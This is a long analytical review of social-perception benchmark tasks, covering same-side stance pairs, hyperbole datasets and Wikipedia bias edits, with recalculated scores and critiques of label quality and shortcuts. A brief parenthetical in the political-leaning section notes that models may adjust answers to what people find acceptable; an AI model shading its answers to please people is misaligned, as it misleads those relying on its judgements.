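| How the data were split | Test arguments also in the training data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | both, for 99.9% of pairs | 86.6 |
| One argument per debate held out | one of the two | 64.5 |
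| By debate, same topics | almost none | 61.4 |
| Train on abortion, test on gay marriage | none | 62.3 |
| Train on gay marriage, test on abortion | none | 61.0 |
| Majority baseline | – | 34.8 |

Most of the apparent skill disappeared when the test arguments had not appeared in training. Seeing one of the two arguments in training helped only a little, which fits the explanation, because the clusters are useful only if the model can place each argument in a cluster.

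Ollinger and colleagues built one of the winning systems. Their larger BERT model was about 91% accurate within topics on pairs held out from the competition's training data, but their entry scored 77% on the official test set, from which the organisers had removed pairs whose labels could be deduced. They also found that BERT beat a simpler baseline even when it received only 32 tokens of text, and did quite well with 64. They attributed this to many arguments being short. Another possible explanation is that the opening words of a post are enough to identify it.

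The corrected scores make it less clear that a classifier can do this task without topic knowledge. Training on the other topic worked as well as training on the same one, as Stein and colleagues had observed, but accuracy was only about 62%, against 53% for always giving the more common answer. Equal scores this low are weak evidence for a general skill. Körner and colleagues concluded that the original hypothesis was "not entirely true" and that difficult pairs need topic knowledge and a deeper representation of meaning.

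Zero-shot testing removes this shortcut, although a model may still have read the portals themselves, where the side of each post is visible.

### Pairs written to defeat a classifier

Körner and colleagues also wrote a small test by hand. They chose 25 short, clear arguments about gay marriage and wrote seven variations of each, making 175 pairs. The table shows their example for the claim "The gay marriage ban goes against human rights". The last column shows how many of the 25 pairs of each kind their best model judged correctly, calculated from their published error counts.

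| Second argument | Kind of variation | Gold label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning gay marriage is not a violation of the human rights. | Negation | Different | 3 |
| Basic rights, including the right to marry, apply to homosexual couples, too. | Paraphrase | Same | 18 |
| Denying gays the right to marry does not violate their human rights. | Negated paraphrase | Different | 7 |
| Denying gays the right to adopt children violates their human rights. | Another argument | Same | 18 |
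| Denying gays the right to adopt children does not violate their human rights. | Another argument, negated | Different | 6 |
| Some say banning gay marriage goes against their human rights. And it sure is. | Citation with agreement | Same | 17 |
| Some say banning gay marriage goes against their human rights. But it is not. | Citation with rejection | Different | 7 |

The model judged 76 of the 175 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 43.4%. Always answering "different side" would have scored 57%, because 100 of the pairs are on different sides, but the model answered "same side" 130 times. It gave that answer for 18 of 25 paraphrases and also for 18 of 25 negated paraphrases, so the negation apparently made no difference. On plain negations, which resemble the original claim most closely, it was wrong 22 times out of 25. One would expect these results from a system that measures similarity of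 wording, and the pair format was supposed to make roughly that kind of comparison sufficient.

The model recognised 18 of the same-side pairs with paraphrases, 18 of those with another argument and 17 of those with a citation, and it did about equally badly on the negated versions of all three. These counts don't really support Körner and colleagues' claim that the model handled paraphrases successfully but failed on the other two, harder variations. It seems to have generally tended to answer "same side" for two texts about gay marriage, rather than being good at paraphrases in particular.

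ALBERT is a small model from 2019 (the "base" version is one of the smallest), so its failure is weak evidence about models in use now. A leading model of 2026 is very unlikely to often overlook the word "not" in a short sentence. Pairs like these are still useful for testing the cheaper classifiers that many research teams use to process large collections of text.

### The 175 pairs in SocKET

SocKET's same-side task also has 175 pairs, and Choi and colleagues cite Körner and colleagues as the source. The hand-made pairs are available separately as *Same Side Stance Classification Adversarial Test Cases* (Hakimi, Körner and colleagues, 2021). The debate posts are in another release, *Same Side Stance Classification Resampled Datasets* (2021), which contains tens of thousands of pairs. SocKET's task is therefore almost certainly the hand-made set. A good score on it would show that a model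 can handle negation, paraphrase and quotation in single sentences about gay marriage, but not that it can follow the long, untidy posts of a real debate.

The missing topic in SocKET's prompt matters little for these pairs, because their wording nearly always makes it obvious.

This set also allows a shortcut, because a variation takes a different side from the original whenever it adds a negation and the same side otherwise. In the example above, a program that answered "different" whenever the second sentence contained the word "not" would get all seven pairs right. A better test would include pairs in which a negation leaves the side unchanged, such as the original claim followed by "It is not fair to ban gay marriage".

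Fine-tuned models could in principle learn the shortcut, because SocKET uses 80% of the pairs for training. Each claim appears in seven pairs, so a random split also puts, on average, nearly five other pairs with a test item's claim into the training data. Körner and colleagues had criticised the same kind of repetition, on a larger scale, in the debate data.

Even so, the fine-tuned DeBERTa scored only 0.66, with a spread of 0.12 between training runs. The test portion has just 17 pairs, as the report on Socialite-Llama showed. The baseline that Choi and colleagues give for the more frequent answer, 0.35, is also what 17 pairs with nine in the larger class would produce. If we treat the score as an accuracy for a rough calculation, its standard error is

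$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{17}} \approx 0.11.$$

A 95% interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.89, so the result is compatible with both guessing and a rather good classifier. The standard error describes how much the score would vary with a different sample of pairs, whereas the published spread of 0.12 comes from repeating the training. The two are similar in size, and either is large enough to make small differences in score meaningless. For example, DeBERTa's score rose from 0.66 to 0.76 when Choi and colleagues first trained it on all SocKET tasks together. On 17 pairs, that gain is fewer than two additional correct answers, so it is weak evidence that social tasks support one another.

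A zero-shot test needs no training data, so a tester could use all 175 pairs. At the same score, that would reduce the standard error to about 0.04. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because the pairs come in groups of seven and a model that misunderstands one claim may get several of its pairs wrong.

### Stance towards a named target

The best-known data in the target-given format are tweets from a competition called SemEval-2016 Task 6. For *A Dataset for Detecting Stance in Tweets*, Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues chose six targets widely debated in the United States. Annotators labelled whether each tweet's writer was in favour of the target, against it or neither. These labels record what readers inferred from a text, unlike the labels from debate portals.

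A tweet can express a stance on a target without mentioning it, and the opinion it states may be about something else. For example, if the target is Donald Trump and a tweet from 2016 praises Hillary Clinton's performance in a debate, most readers would infer that the writer opposes Trump. This stance is implicit, and it differs from the tweet's sentiment, which is positive.

Implicit stance also makes "neither" a difficult label. Two annotators may understand a tweet praising Clinton in the same way but require different amounts of evidence, so one infers a stance on Trump while the other chooses "neither" because the tweet doesn't mention him. A model that requires more evidence than the annotators will lose points on implicit tweets even if it understands them, and one that requires less will lose points on neutral tweets. The wording of the instruction can change how much evidence the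 model requires, for instance by asking what the writer "probably" thinks.

Other datasets define the third label differently. *WIBA* (Irani, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses the labels "argument in favor", "argument against" and "no argument", and requires an argument to contain both a claim and a reason for it. A tweet that only cheers for a candidate would be in favour under the 2016 scheme but "no argument" under *WIBA*'s. A zero-shot prompt that gives only the label words leaves out this requirement, so part of a model's score depends on whether the tester explains it.

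Irani and colleagues also show that finding an argument's target can be a separate task. One of their examples argues that people should not have to limit themselves to one partner, without using a word like "monogamy" or "polygamy". Another mentions nuclear weapons, dictators, despots, revolution and social change, but its claim is about nuclear weapons and the rest is part of the reasoning. Their best stance models reached F1 scores between 71 and 78 on three datasets, compared with 53 to 58 for an earlier BERT system. Irani and colleagues fine-tuned these models, which had six to eight billion weights, so the scores are not zero-shot results.

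The choice of target can even determine whether two people agree. Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues (2025), in *From Argumentation to Deliberation*, discuss two people who argue about a ban on hunting. One supports hunting for food but opposes trophy hunting, and the other opposes both. They both care about sustainability. The same-side format would put them on different sides, which is right about hunting for food but hides their agreement on the other two points. Plenz and colleagues instead record a stance of −1, 0 or 1 towards each of several narrower concepts:

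| Concept | First person | Second person | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting for food | 1 | −1 | Disagree |
| Trophy hunting | −1 | −1 | Agree |
| Sustainability | 1 | 1 | Agree |
| Eating meat | 1 | 0 | Neither |

One of their methods for filling in such a table is to ask GPT-4o about each concept, with either no solved examples or two. This makes fuller use of a general model than a single yes-or-no question does, because the same instruction works for any concept the tester names. Prompting also largely achieves the purpose of the pair format, since a model that has already learned a lot about most topics people debate needs no separate training for each one. GPT-4's high zero-shot score on the tweets about Trump was an early sign of this, unless it came from memorised labels.

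### What a political leaning would do to the scores

A model with a political leaning might label stances unevenly. For example, it could recognise support more readily than opposition when the position is one it tends to endorse, or label an ambiguous tweet as criticism when its own output about the politician tends to be negative. Such errors matter more to a political scientist than random ones, which blur a comparison between two groups of writers, because they can create a difference that doesn't exist.

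The same-side format is badly suited to detecting this. Suppose again that a model judges each argument separately, and that it is right with probability $m + d$ on pro arguments and $m - d$ on con arguments, so that $d$ measures its lean. If pro and con are equally common and half of the pairs are on the same side, its accuracy is

$$1 - 2m + 2m^2 + 2d^2$$

on same-side pairs and

$$1 - 2m + 2m^2 - 2d^2$$

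on different-side pairs. The lean cancels out of the average. A model that is 80% accurate on both kinds of argument gets 68% of the pairs right, and so does one that is 95% accurate on pro arguments and 65% accurate on con arguments. The lopsided model does better on same-side pairs (72.5%) than on different-side pairs (63.5%), but a general habit of answering "same side" would produce a similar gap.

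A political lean is easier to find when the target is named. For targets associated with the left and with the right, a tester can compare how often the model mistakes "favour" for "against" with how often it makes the reverse mistake. Uneven errors don't prove a political lean, because supporters of one target may write more sarcastically than supporters of another. A cleaner experiment is to change only the stated party of the text's author. If the label for an explicit statement such as "I will vote against this bill" changes with the party, the model is using the party where it has no bearing on the answer.

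The same change can be reasonable for implicit statements. "We all know what this bill will do" probably expresses support if the bill's sponsor says it and opposition if the leader of the other party does. People also use what they know about the speaker to interpret such statements. Whether a model should do so depends on what the annotators could see when they labelled the text. If they saw only the tweet, a model that recognises its famous author may infer the writer's view more accurately than they did and be marked wrong for it.

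A score for overall accuracy cannot separate these cases. Nor does a model's performance on a political questionnaire settle the matter, because a model could express left-leaning opinions when asked and still label other people's opinions evenly. (Models may also adjust their answers to what people find acceptable, which bears on what any of these scores allow one to conclude.)

### How far taking sides is a social judgement

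Most of the hand-made pairs test whether a model can work out what a sentence commits its writer to. Recognising that "does not violate" reverses "violates" is a matter of language and logic. The citation pairs are a little closer to social perception because the reader has to separate the view a writer reports from the view the writer holds, though the final sentence states the writer's view outright. None of these pairs requires a sense of tone or of the relationship between two people, which is central to judging politeness.

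The labels for the pairs about adoption are more open to dispute. Someone can consistently believe that a ban on gay marriage violates human rights but a ban on adoption by gay couples does not. The gold label "different side" is still a sensible guess, because someone who says the adoption ban does not violate human rights is more likely to oppose gay marriage. That guess relies on knowing which opinions tend to go together in a society, and this knowledge can be out of date or wrong for a particular country.

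This problem can arise even when one argument simply negates the other. One writer might say that a ban on gay marriage violates a human right, and another might say that it doesn't but still want to abolish the ban because it is unkind or pointless. They would disagree about the claim but be on the same side of the issue. SocKET's question doesn't specify whether it is asking about the claim or the issue.

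Implicit stance depends much more on social knowledge. To read praise for one candidate as opposition to another, a reader must know that the two are rivals and that few people support both. To understand "Great, another speech about the wall", the reader must also notice the sarcasm. Tweets like these come closer than SocKET's pairs to testing the perception of other people, and human readers have the most reason to disagree about them. A model that answered "neither" because the text doesn't strictly imply a position would be applying a defensible standard of evidence, but a stricter one than people usually apply when reading one another.

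## Judging whether a sentence is hyperbole

Hyperbole is deliberate exaggeration along some scale, such as time, size or quality. Like sarcasm, it is not meant to be taken literally.

The text alone may not settle whether a sentence is hyperbole. "I waited for years" is hyperbole if the speaker was waiting for a bus, but probably a plain fact if they were waiting for a kidney transplant. *A Computational Exploration of Exaggeration* (Troiano, Strapparava and colleagues, 2018) gives the similar example of "It took ages to build the castle", which is an exaggeration about a sandcastle but can be literally true of a fortress.

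### Lies, metaphors and intensifiers

Troiano and colleagues require a hyperbole to have a non-literal meaning, a shift up or down a scale, and an evaluation of the subject.

Hyperbole differs from lying because the speaker does not intend it to be taken literally. Someone who complains "it took you centuries to get dressed" expects the hearer to infer something milder, such as "far too long". An angler who overstates a fish's weight by five kilos and hopes to be believed is also exaggerating, but is lying.

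Hyperbole exaggerates where something falls on a scale, whereas metaphor usually describes one kind of thing as if it were another. Some expressions do both, such as "I was petrified", which describes fear in terms of stone and also exaggerates, because stones are completely motionless.

Plain intensification is harder to separate from hyperbole. "Being out of fashion is very bad" is emphatic, but the speaker may mean exactly that. In *MOVER*, Zhang and Wan (2021) built a system that rewrites literal sentences as hyperboles, and it changed "very bad" to "sheer hell". When the system only changed "exaggerated" to "greatly exaggerated", they counted it as a failure. But *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* treats words such as "very" and "really" as a "dishonest" kind of hyperbole, because the thing they emphasize need not be true. Troiano and colleagues also count some sentences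 as hyperbole that few people would find absurd, such as "Everybody loves chocolate".

In *Expressing affect with hyperbole and hyperbolic figures*, Popa-Wyatt argues that speakers use hyperbole for emphasis rather than for the sake of exaggeration. Speakers overstate to express surprise or another feeling about how far reality differed from what they expected or wanted. On this view too, a hearer needs some idea of what was normal in the situation.

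### How people interpret an impossible price

Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, studied hyperbole about prices. Participants read about someone who had bought an electric kettle, a watch or a laptop. A friend asked whether it was expensive, the buyer named a price, and participants judged how likely various actual prices were. In a second experiment, participants were also told the actual price and judged how likely the buyer was to find the item expensive. They rated this as more likely when the buyer had overstated the price than when the buyer had stated it correctly.

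Kao and colleagues explain such judgements with a model in which the listener reasons about why the speaker chose that number. Let $s$ be the actual price, $a$ whether the buyer finds it expensive, $u$ the stated price, and $g$ the buyer's goal, which may be to convey the price, the feeling or both. The listener's belief after hearing $u$ is

$$P(s,a \mid u) \;\propto\; P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\sum_{g} P(g)\,S(u \mid s,a,g),$$

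where $S$ is the probability that a buyer with goal $g$ would state that price. The buyer favours statements from which a literal-minded hearer would learn what the buyer wants to convey.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a kettle costs $10,000 one time in a thousand and $50 otherwise. One buyer in ten finds a $50 kettle expensive, and everyone finds a $10,000 kettle expensive. The three goals are equally common, and the buyer can only say "$50" or "$10,000".

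Take an annoyed buyer who paid $50. If the only goal is to convey annoyance, "$10,000" works better, because a literal-minded hearer would infer annoyance with probability 1 instead of 0.1. The buyer therefore says it with probability 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91. With either of the other goals the buyer would never say it, since it gets the price wrong. Averaged over the three goals, the probability is about 0.30. For a buyer who really paid $10,000, the same calculation gives 0.97. The listener then weighs these by how common each case is:

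- The kettle cost $50 and the buyer is annoyed: 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.30 ≈ 0.030.
- The kettle cost $10,000 and the buyer is annoyed: 0.001 × 1 × 0.97 ≈ 0.001.

The listener is about 97% sure that the buyer is exaggerating. If one item in five cost $10,000, as might be true of luxury watches, the same statement would have only an 11% chance of being hyperbole. The full model's predictions correlated strongly with people's judgements.

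*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same scenarios. The models' estimates of each price's probability correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, but their interpretations of what a buyer meant correlated at only 0.37 to 0.53. The models generally took extreme prices too literally. Only Claude became consistently more likely to infer exaggeration as the stated price rose.

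The models had the relevant knowledge but often failed to apply it. Adding one worked example of the reasoning to the prompt raised the correlations to between 0.56 and 0.60. Prompts that mentioned only typical prices or only the speaker's goals helped about as much. Some of the remaining gap may come from the answer format, since the models had to write a probability for every price and Gemini's ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale. The models date from 2024, and newer ones that reason before answering may apply this knowledge without such prompts.

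### HYPO and its literal counterparts

Troiano and colleagues built HYPO, the first dataset for detecting hyperbole. They gathered 804 candidate exaggerations, inventing some and collecting the others by hand from sources such as cartoon scripts, advertisements, love letters and clickbait headlines. They wanted sentences that readers could recognise as exaggerated without context, so the castle sentence would also have to say that a little brother destroyed the castle minutes later.

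Crowd workers judged these candidates together with 50 literal sentences, with five judgements planned for each. HYPO kept the 709 sentences that at least three of five workers called hyperbole. The workers also marked the exaggerated words and rewrote each sentence without the exaggeration. The researchers then searched Wikipedia and other web text for literal uses of the marked words. The result is three sets of sentences:

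| Set | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbole | 709 | Her morning jog turned into a marathon. |
| Literal paraphrase | 709 | Her morning jog turned into a very long run. |
| Same words, literal use | 698 | There is a marathon in the city today. |

All five workers agreed on 58.5% of the 750 sentences with five reliable judgements, and pairs of workers agreed 80.2% of the time. Troiano and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but they did not correct it for chance, and nearly all the sentences were candidates for hyperbole. Given the agreement figures and the 709 sentences with a majority for "hyperbole", at least 83% of all judgements must have been "hyperbole". Chance agreement was therefore at least 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72, which gives a kappa of at most about 0.3. Even allowing for the imbalance between the classes, the 80.2% is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

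The literal sentences may be recognizable by their wording or style alone. People who tone down an exaggeration tend to write phrases such as "very long" or "a lot of times", so a trained classifier can learn that these phrases indicate a literal sentence. The contrast sentences prevent a classifier from relying on words like "marathon", but many have the neutral style of an encyclopedia, which also indicates a literal sentence.

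The early classifiers did better when the two classes differed in wording. Their best accuracy was 72% at telling hyperboles from paraphrases and 68% at telling them from literal sentences with the same words. Guessing gives about 50%. Classifiers using nine hand-designed measures, such as how vivid, emotional or unexpected the words were, reached 66% on the first task but only 52% on the second.

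### HYPO-L, a dataset of suspected hyperboles

SocKET uses a different dataset, HYPO-L, which Zhang and Wan made while looking for sentences to train their rewriting system. They fine-tuned BERT on HYPO and ran it on 767,531 sentences from an online dictionary of example sentences. BERT flagged 93,297 as hyperbole. Zhang and Wan drew 5,000 of these at random and had two students proficient in English judge each one. They kept only the 3,226 on which both agreed: 1,007 hyperboles and 2,219 literal sentences.

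BERT had classified every sentence in HYPO-L as hyperbole, including the literal ones. Words typical of hyperbole should therefore be common in both classes, which makes the dataset harder to solve by spotting them. But the dataset leaves out any hyperbole that BERT missed. Zhang and Wan say they preferred precision to finding more hyperboles. That was sensible for their purpose, but it is a drawback in a test of perception, because the missing sentences may include many of the less obvious exaggerations.

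BERT also seems to have learned patterns specific to HYPO. It was 80% accurate on HYPO's test sentences, but among the sentences it flagged elsewhere, only 31% of those the annotators agreed on were hyperbole. Even the 80% is modest if two thirds of the test sentences were literal, as in HYPO as a whole, because always answering "literal" would then score about 67%. Zhang and Wan compare the 80% with the 72% of earlier classifiers, but those were tested on balanced classes.

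HYPO-L's two annotators agreed on 64.5% of the 5,000 sentences. The fairest comparison is with HYPO's 80.2% agreement between pairs of annotators. Zhang and Wan call their figure comparable to HYPO's 58.5%, but that required five people to agree. If both HYPO-L annotators answered "hyperbole" equally often, their kappa was about 0.25, so people found the task difficult in both datasets. HYPO-L leaves out the 1,774 sentences on which the annotators disagreed, so a model's score reflects only cases clear enough for two people to agree on. Borderline exaggerations like "Everybody loves chocolate" are probably underrepresented.

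### The majority baseline and the fine-tuned score

About 69% of HYPO-L's sentences are literal, so a system that always answers "No" is 69% accurate. Its F1 is 0 for hyperbole, and for literal sentences it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 2219}{2 \times 2219 + 1007} \approx 0.815.$$

The average of the two is 0.41, the majority baseline that Choi and colleagues report. Random guessing scores higher on this measure, at 0.48, because it labels half of the hyperboles correctly.

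The fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 0.74. On a test set of 323 sentences (a tenth of the data) with 101 hyperboles, a classifier would get this score if it found 65 of the hyperboles and wrongly flagged 35 literal sentences. Its accuracy would be 78%. So a model can score well above both baselines and still miss more than a third of the hyperboles.

Training DeBERTa first on all of SocKET's trustworthiness tasks lowered the score to 0.71, so learning to detect deception, propaganda and bragging apparently did not help with hyperbole. This fits the theory, since people who deceive want others to believe them, unlike people who use hyperbole.

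### Zero-shot results

Hyperbole has received less attention than other figurative language. The survey by Song and colleagues covers eight subjective language tasks, including metaphor and sarcasm but not hyperbole. In *Identifying Exaggerated Language* (2020), Kong, Li and colleagues created the first Chinese dataset for detecting hyperbole in sentences. Zhang and Wan count 2,680 hyperboles in it. Testing models on this dataset would be a useful check on English results, because stock exaggerations differ between languages.

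Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hyperbole and Metaphor Detection with Their Bidirectional Dynamic Interaction and Emotion Knowledge*, tested zero-shot prompts. Their simplest prompt asks a language model to label a sentence for hyperbole and metaphor together. Their own method, EmoBi, has the model analyze the sentence's emotion, identify what the sentence compares with what, use its judgement about metaphor to decide whether the sentence is hyperbole, and check the result. The table compares F1 scores for hyperbole.

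| Method | HYPO | HYPO-L |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa fine-tuned on hyperbole and metaphor | 88.1 | 68.7 |
| Simple prompt | 79.8 | 69.1 |
| Prompt to think step by step | 83.2 | 72.8 |
| EmoBi | 90.8 | 79.3 |

Fine-tuning beats the simple prompt by eight points on HYPO but does not beat it on HYPO-L. This may be because part of the advantage on HYPO comes from its paraphrases and contrast sentences, though noisier labels in HYPO-L could also explain the difference.

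These F1 scores are not directly comparable with SocKET's macro-F1. The simple prompt had 62.4% precision and 77.3% recall on HYPO-L. If those figures are for the hyperbole class and the tested sentences had HYPO-L's usual class sizes, they correspond to a macro-F1 of about 0.76. A prompted model would then have done at least as well as the fine-tuned DeBERTa.

Zheng and colleagues attribute EmoBi's gains to emotion and to the link between hyperbole and metaphor. Removing the emotion step lowered F1 on HYPO-L by 4.6 points, more than removing any other step. This fits the idea that hyperbole conveys feeling, but each step also lets the model do more reasoning about the sentence. Replacing the emotion step with one of the same length about an irrelevant property would be a better comparison. GPT-4o did better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on all four of their datasets, so today's leading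 models would probably score higher.

### Stock exaggerations and literal extremes

Troiano and colleagues looked at 93 hyperboles that all of their classifiers had missed, such as "They will die of envy". Annotators had rated 50 as conventional and 43 as creative. Because the test set had equal numbers of both, Troiano and colleagues concluded that conventional hyperboles are harder to detect, but a difference of seven could easily be chance. It is still plausible that conventional hyperboles were harder for those classifiers, because they relied heavily on unexpected combinations of words and the words of a stock phrase often occur together.

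A language model has seen stock exaggerations many times, but it can still take them as ordinary descriptions. In examples from Zheng and colleagues, the model given the simple prompt missed the exaggeration in a sentence about being tired from shopping and in another about a person frozen like a statue. The examples were chosen to show where EmoBi helps, so we can't tell from them how common such errors are.

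The overall figures suggest that the simple prompt more often made the opposite mistake. On the same assumptions as before, its precision and recall on HYPO-L imply that it labelled roughly 470 literal sentences as hyperbole and missed roughly 230 hyperboles. The false alarms likely include sentences that state a literal extreme. "Everest is the highest mountain in the world" contains a superlative but exaggerates nothing, and a model that reacts to extreme words would mislabel it. Other false alarms may be sentences like "Everybody loves chocolate", which the model counted as hyperbole and the annotators did not. In those cases the model may have understood the sentence but applied the term more broadly than the annotators did.

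### Perceiving exaggeration and knowing the word

SocKET's question, "is it a hyperbole?", depends on a technical term. Someone who has never learned the word could understand "I've told you a million times" and still be unable to answer. It is also possible to know the definition but apply it by looking for large numbers and superlatives, without understanding the sentence. Current models can define the word, so vocabulary is unlikely to be their main obstacle. The difficulty is deciding which stock phrases and intensifiers count, which the crowd workers who labelled HYPO also had to do, with minimal instructions.

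"Is this exaggerated?" is easier to understand, but it also covers sentences that aren't hyperbole, such as the angler's lie about the fish or an honest overestimate of a crowd's size. A model could therefore answer the new question correctly and be marked wrong under HYPO-L's labels. (Changing the wording can also shift a model's answers for reasons unrelated to meaning.) "Does the writer mean this literally?" would exclude the lie and the honest mistake, but it would include metaphors that exaggerate nothing. A tester could ask both questions and count a sentence as hyperbole only if it is exaggerated and not meant literally.

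Kao and colleagues' method avoids these terms by asking what the kettle probably cost. The same approach works for "I waited for years". A tester could add that the speaker was waiting for a bus, or for a transplant, and ask people and models how long the wait probably was. A model that interprets the sentence as people do should estimate minutes for the bus and years for the transplant.

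## Judging which of two sentences is biased

In the bias task, a model reads two versions of a sentence from Wikipedia and must say which one is biased. One version appeared in an article until an editor objected to it and replaced it with the other. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected these pairs for *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* to study language that should be neutral but is skewed by feelings, opinions or taste, which they call subjective bias.

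### Wikipedia's idea of neutrality

The standard comes from Wikipedia's neutral-point-of-view policy, under which articles should represent all significant published views "fairly, proportionately, and as far as possible without bias". Editors should not state opinions or contested claims as facts, or established facts as opinions. They should also avoid judgmental language and indicate how prominent the opposing views are. Checking this last requirement takes a whole article, so pairs of sentences mainly test wording.

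In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky studied edits made under this policy and found two kinds of bias. Framing bias comes from words that praise or condemn, or that belong to one side of a dispute. Epistemological bias comes from wording that makes a claim seem more or less believable, often by taking its truth for granted. Pryzant and colleagues added demographic bias, meaning assumptions about gender, race or other demographic categories, and sorted a random sample of 500 pairs by hand.

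| Kind | Before the edit | After the edit | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | gameplay is pilfered from DDR | gameplay is based on DDR | 57.7% |
| Epistemological | books revealing a vast world conspiracy | books alleging a vast world conspiracy | 25.0% |
| Demographic | a lead programmer usually spends his career | lead programmers often spend their careers | 11.7% |

The remaining 5.6% were noise, meaning edits that had nothing to do with bias.

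Some of these judgements depend only on tone. "Fantastic reproductions" is clearly more favourable than "accurate reproductions". Others depend on knowing the dispute, such as whether an army "liberated" or "captured" part of a city. In a sample of 100 edits, Recasens and colleagues found 38 one-sided terms of this second type and 19 intensifiers like "fantastic".

Whether a phrase shows epistemological bias can also depend on the facts. To "point out" something implies that it is true. In one of their examples, an editor replaced "pointed out" with "said", and in another, an editor introduced "points out". Both edits can be right, because a verb that presupposes a claim is true is neutral if reliable sources accept the claim and biased if only one side does. A model that always chose the sentence with "point out" as the biased one would get one of these two pairs wrong.

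### How an edit becomes a gold label

Pryzant and colleagues found 423,823 Wikipedia revisions from 2004 to 2019 whose editors gave neutrality as their reason in a comment. They dropped revisions that changed more than one sentence, fewer than four characters or more than half the words. They also dropped those that corrected spelling or grammar, added references or links, or changed only things like tables and punctuation. Then they matched each old sentence with its replacement and discarded the pairs with the most unequal lengths.

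The resulting Wiki Neutrality Corpus has 181,496 pairs. The sentences average 28 words, and the editor revised about four of them. In 55,503 pairs the editor changed or deleted a single word. SocKET's bias task draws on this corpus.

The gold label records only which sentence came first. No panel judged the pairs, and an editor who wants to push a view can also write "neutrality" in the comment. The hand-checked sample shows that most of the edits concerned bias, but not that other editors would have approved of them. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair about a clinic offering herbal medicine and acupuncture. The editor changed the claim that the clinic "can treat" many conditions to "treats", so the label marks the more cautious sentence as the biased one.

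Some evidence suggests that such cases are not typical. Pryzant and colleagues showed crowd workers original and edited sentences without saying which was which, and asked them to compare the two for bias on a scale from −2 to 2. The editors' versions averaged −0.55, meaning the workers generally found them less biased. However, the preference was modest, and the workers agreed with one another only moderately.

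Experience with Wikipedia also seems to matter. Editors with less than a month's experience made 15% of the edits in the corpus, compared with 34% in a random sample of all edits. People may learn the standard of neutrality on the site.

### How well people find the biased word

Recasens and colleagues took 230 sentences in which an editor had changed one word to make the sentence more neutral, and asked crowd workers to name the word that caused the bias. The workers saw Wikipedia's definition of a biased statement and two examples. Ten workers answered for each sentence.

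Individual workers' answers matched the editor's choice 30% of the time, compared with about 2% for a word picked at random. The most popular answer for each sentence matched 37% of the time, and the editor's word was among the three most popular answers for 59% of the sentences. Workers often disagreed with one another: two workers gave the same word 40.7% of the time, versus 5.1% expected by chance, for a kappa of about 0.38.

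One worker commented that some of the biases "seemed very slight if existent at all". In a sentence saying that some Christians "eschew orthodox theology", people tended to pick "eschew" as the biased word because it sounds negative, but the editor had replaced "orthodox", which implies that one theology is the correct one.

Pryzant and colleagues tested about 3,000 crowd workers on a newer set of sentences and found that the workers picked the editor's word 54% of the time. They describe the earlier study's workers as untrained, which may explain part of the difference, but the sentences also differed. Their best trained detector reached 76%.

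The detector had learned from about 50,000 examples of what Wikipedia's editors change, while the workers had a definition and some examples, so the comparison doesn't show that the detector perceives bias better than people do. The editor's choice is also often only one of several reasonable ones. Pryzant and colleagues looked at 50 errors by systems that rewrite biased sentences. In 42% of them, the system made a different change from the editor's, and about four in five of those changes still made the sentence neutral.

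Neither experiment gives a human score for SocKET's task, because choosing between two versions of a sentence is easier than finding the biased word in a sentence already known to be biased. Comparing the two versions shows the reader which words are in question.

### Two sentences are easier than one

The fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 0.96 on the bias pairs, close to the highest score one could expect. If 5.6% of the edits have nothing to do with bias and their direction is unpredictable, even a perfect judge of bias would get about half of them wrong and score about 0.97.

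Judging one sentence at a time is much harder. Dadu, Pant and Mamidi (2020), in *Towards Detection of Subjective Bias using Contextualized Word Embeddings*, fine-tuned several BERT-like models to label single sentences from the same corpus as biased or neutral. The best single model was 71.1% accurate and the best combination of models was 71.6% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of this gap would exist even if pairs gave nothing away. Suppose a classifier assigns each sentence a bias score, that the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, and that biased sentences score higher by $d$ standard deviations on average. With the best cut-off, its accuracy on single sentences is $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If it instead compares two sentences and picks the higher score, and its errors on them are independent, its accuracy is

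$$P(\text{pair correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

An accuracy of 71.6% on single sentences implies $d \approx 1.14$, which gives 79% on pairs. Something else must explain the gap between 79% and 96%.

Part of the gain from pairing is probably legitimate. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so the errors on them are not independent. A classifier may label a sentence about abortion as biased simply because of its topic, but its partner has the same topic, so the error cancels out in a comparison. The pair format also removes an ambiguity in the labels. A "neutral" sentence in this corpus is one that an editor has just revised, and it may still contain bias that the editor overlooked or tolerated. In one pair about a wrestler, the editor's version kept the word "gimmick". A model that labels this sentence as biased is marked wrong when the sentence is presented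 alone, but in a pair it only has to pick the more biased version.

The two results also come from different models and training set-ups. Dadu and colleagues apparently shuffled individual sentences before setting a tenth aside for testing. For most test sentences, the training data would then have contained a nearly identical sentence with the opposite label, which could easily have misled the models.

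The choice of neutral sentences can also change the score on single sentences. Hube and Fetahu (2018), in *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language*, detected biased statements with a precision of 0.917, compared with 0.733 for the best combination in the later study. Dadu and colleagues object that most of the earlier experiments took revisions only from certain types of articles, and that the one more general test had only 100 items, all from one article.

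### What a pair gives away

A trained model may also exploit differences between the versions that have little to do with bias. The simplest is length, since editors often neutralise a sentence by deleting a word, which leaves the neutral version shorter. Choi and colleagues compare their results only with random answers (0.50) and the majority baseline (0.33), so they don't show how well a length rule alone would do. But two other results allow a rough estimate.

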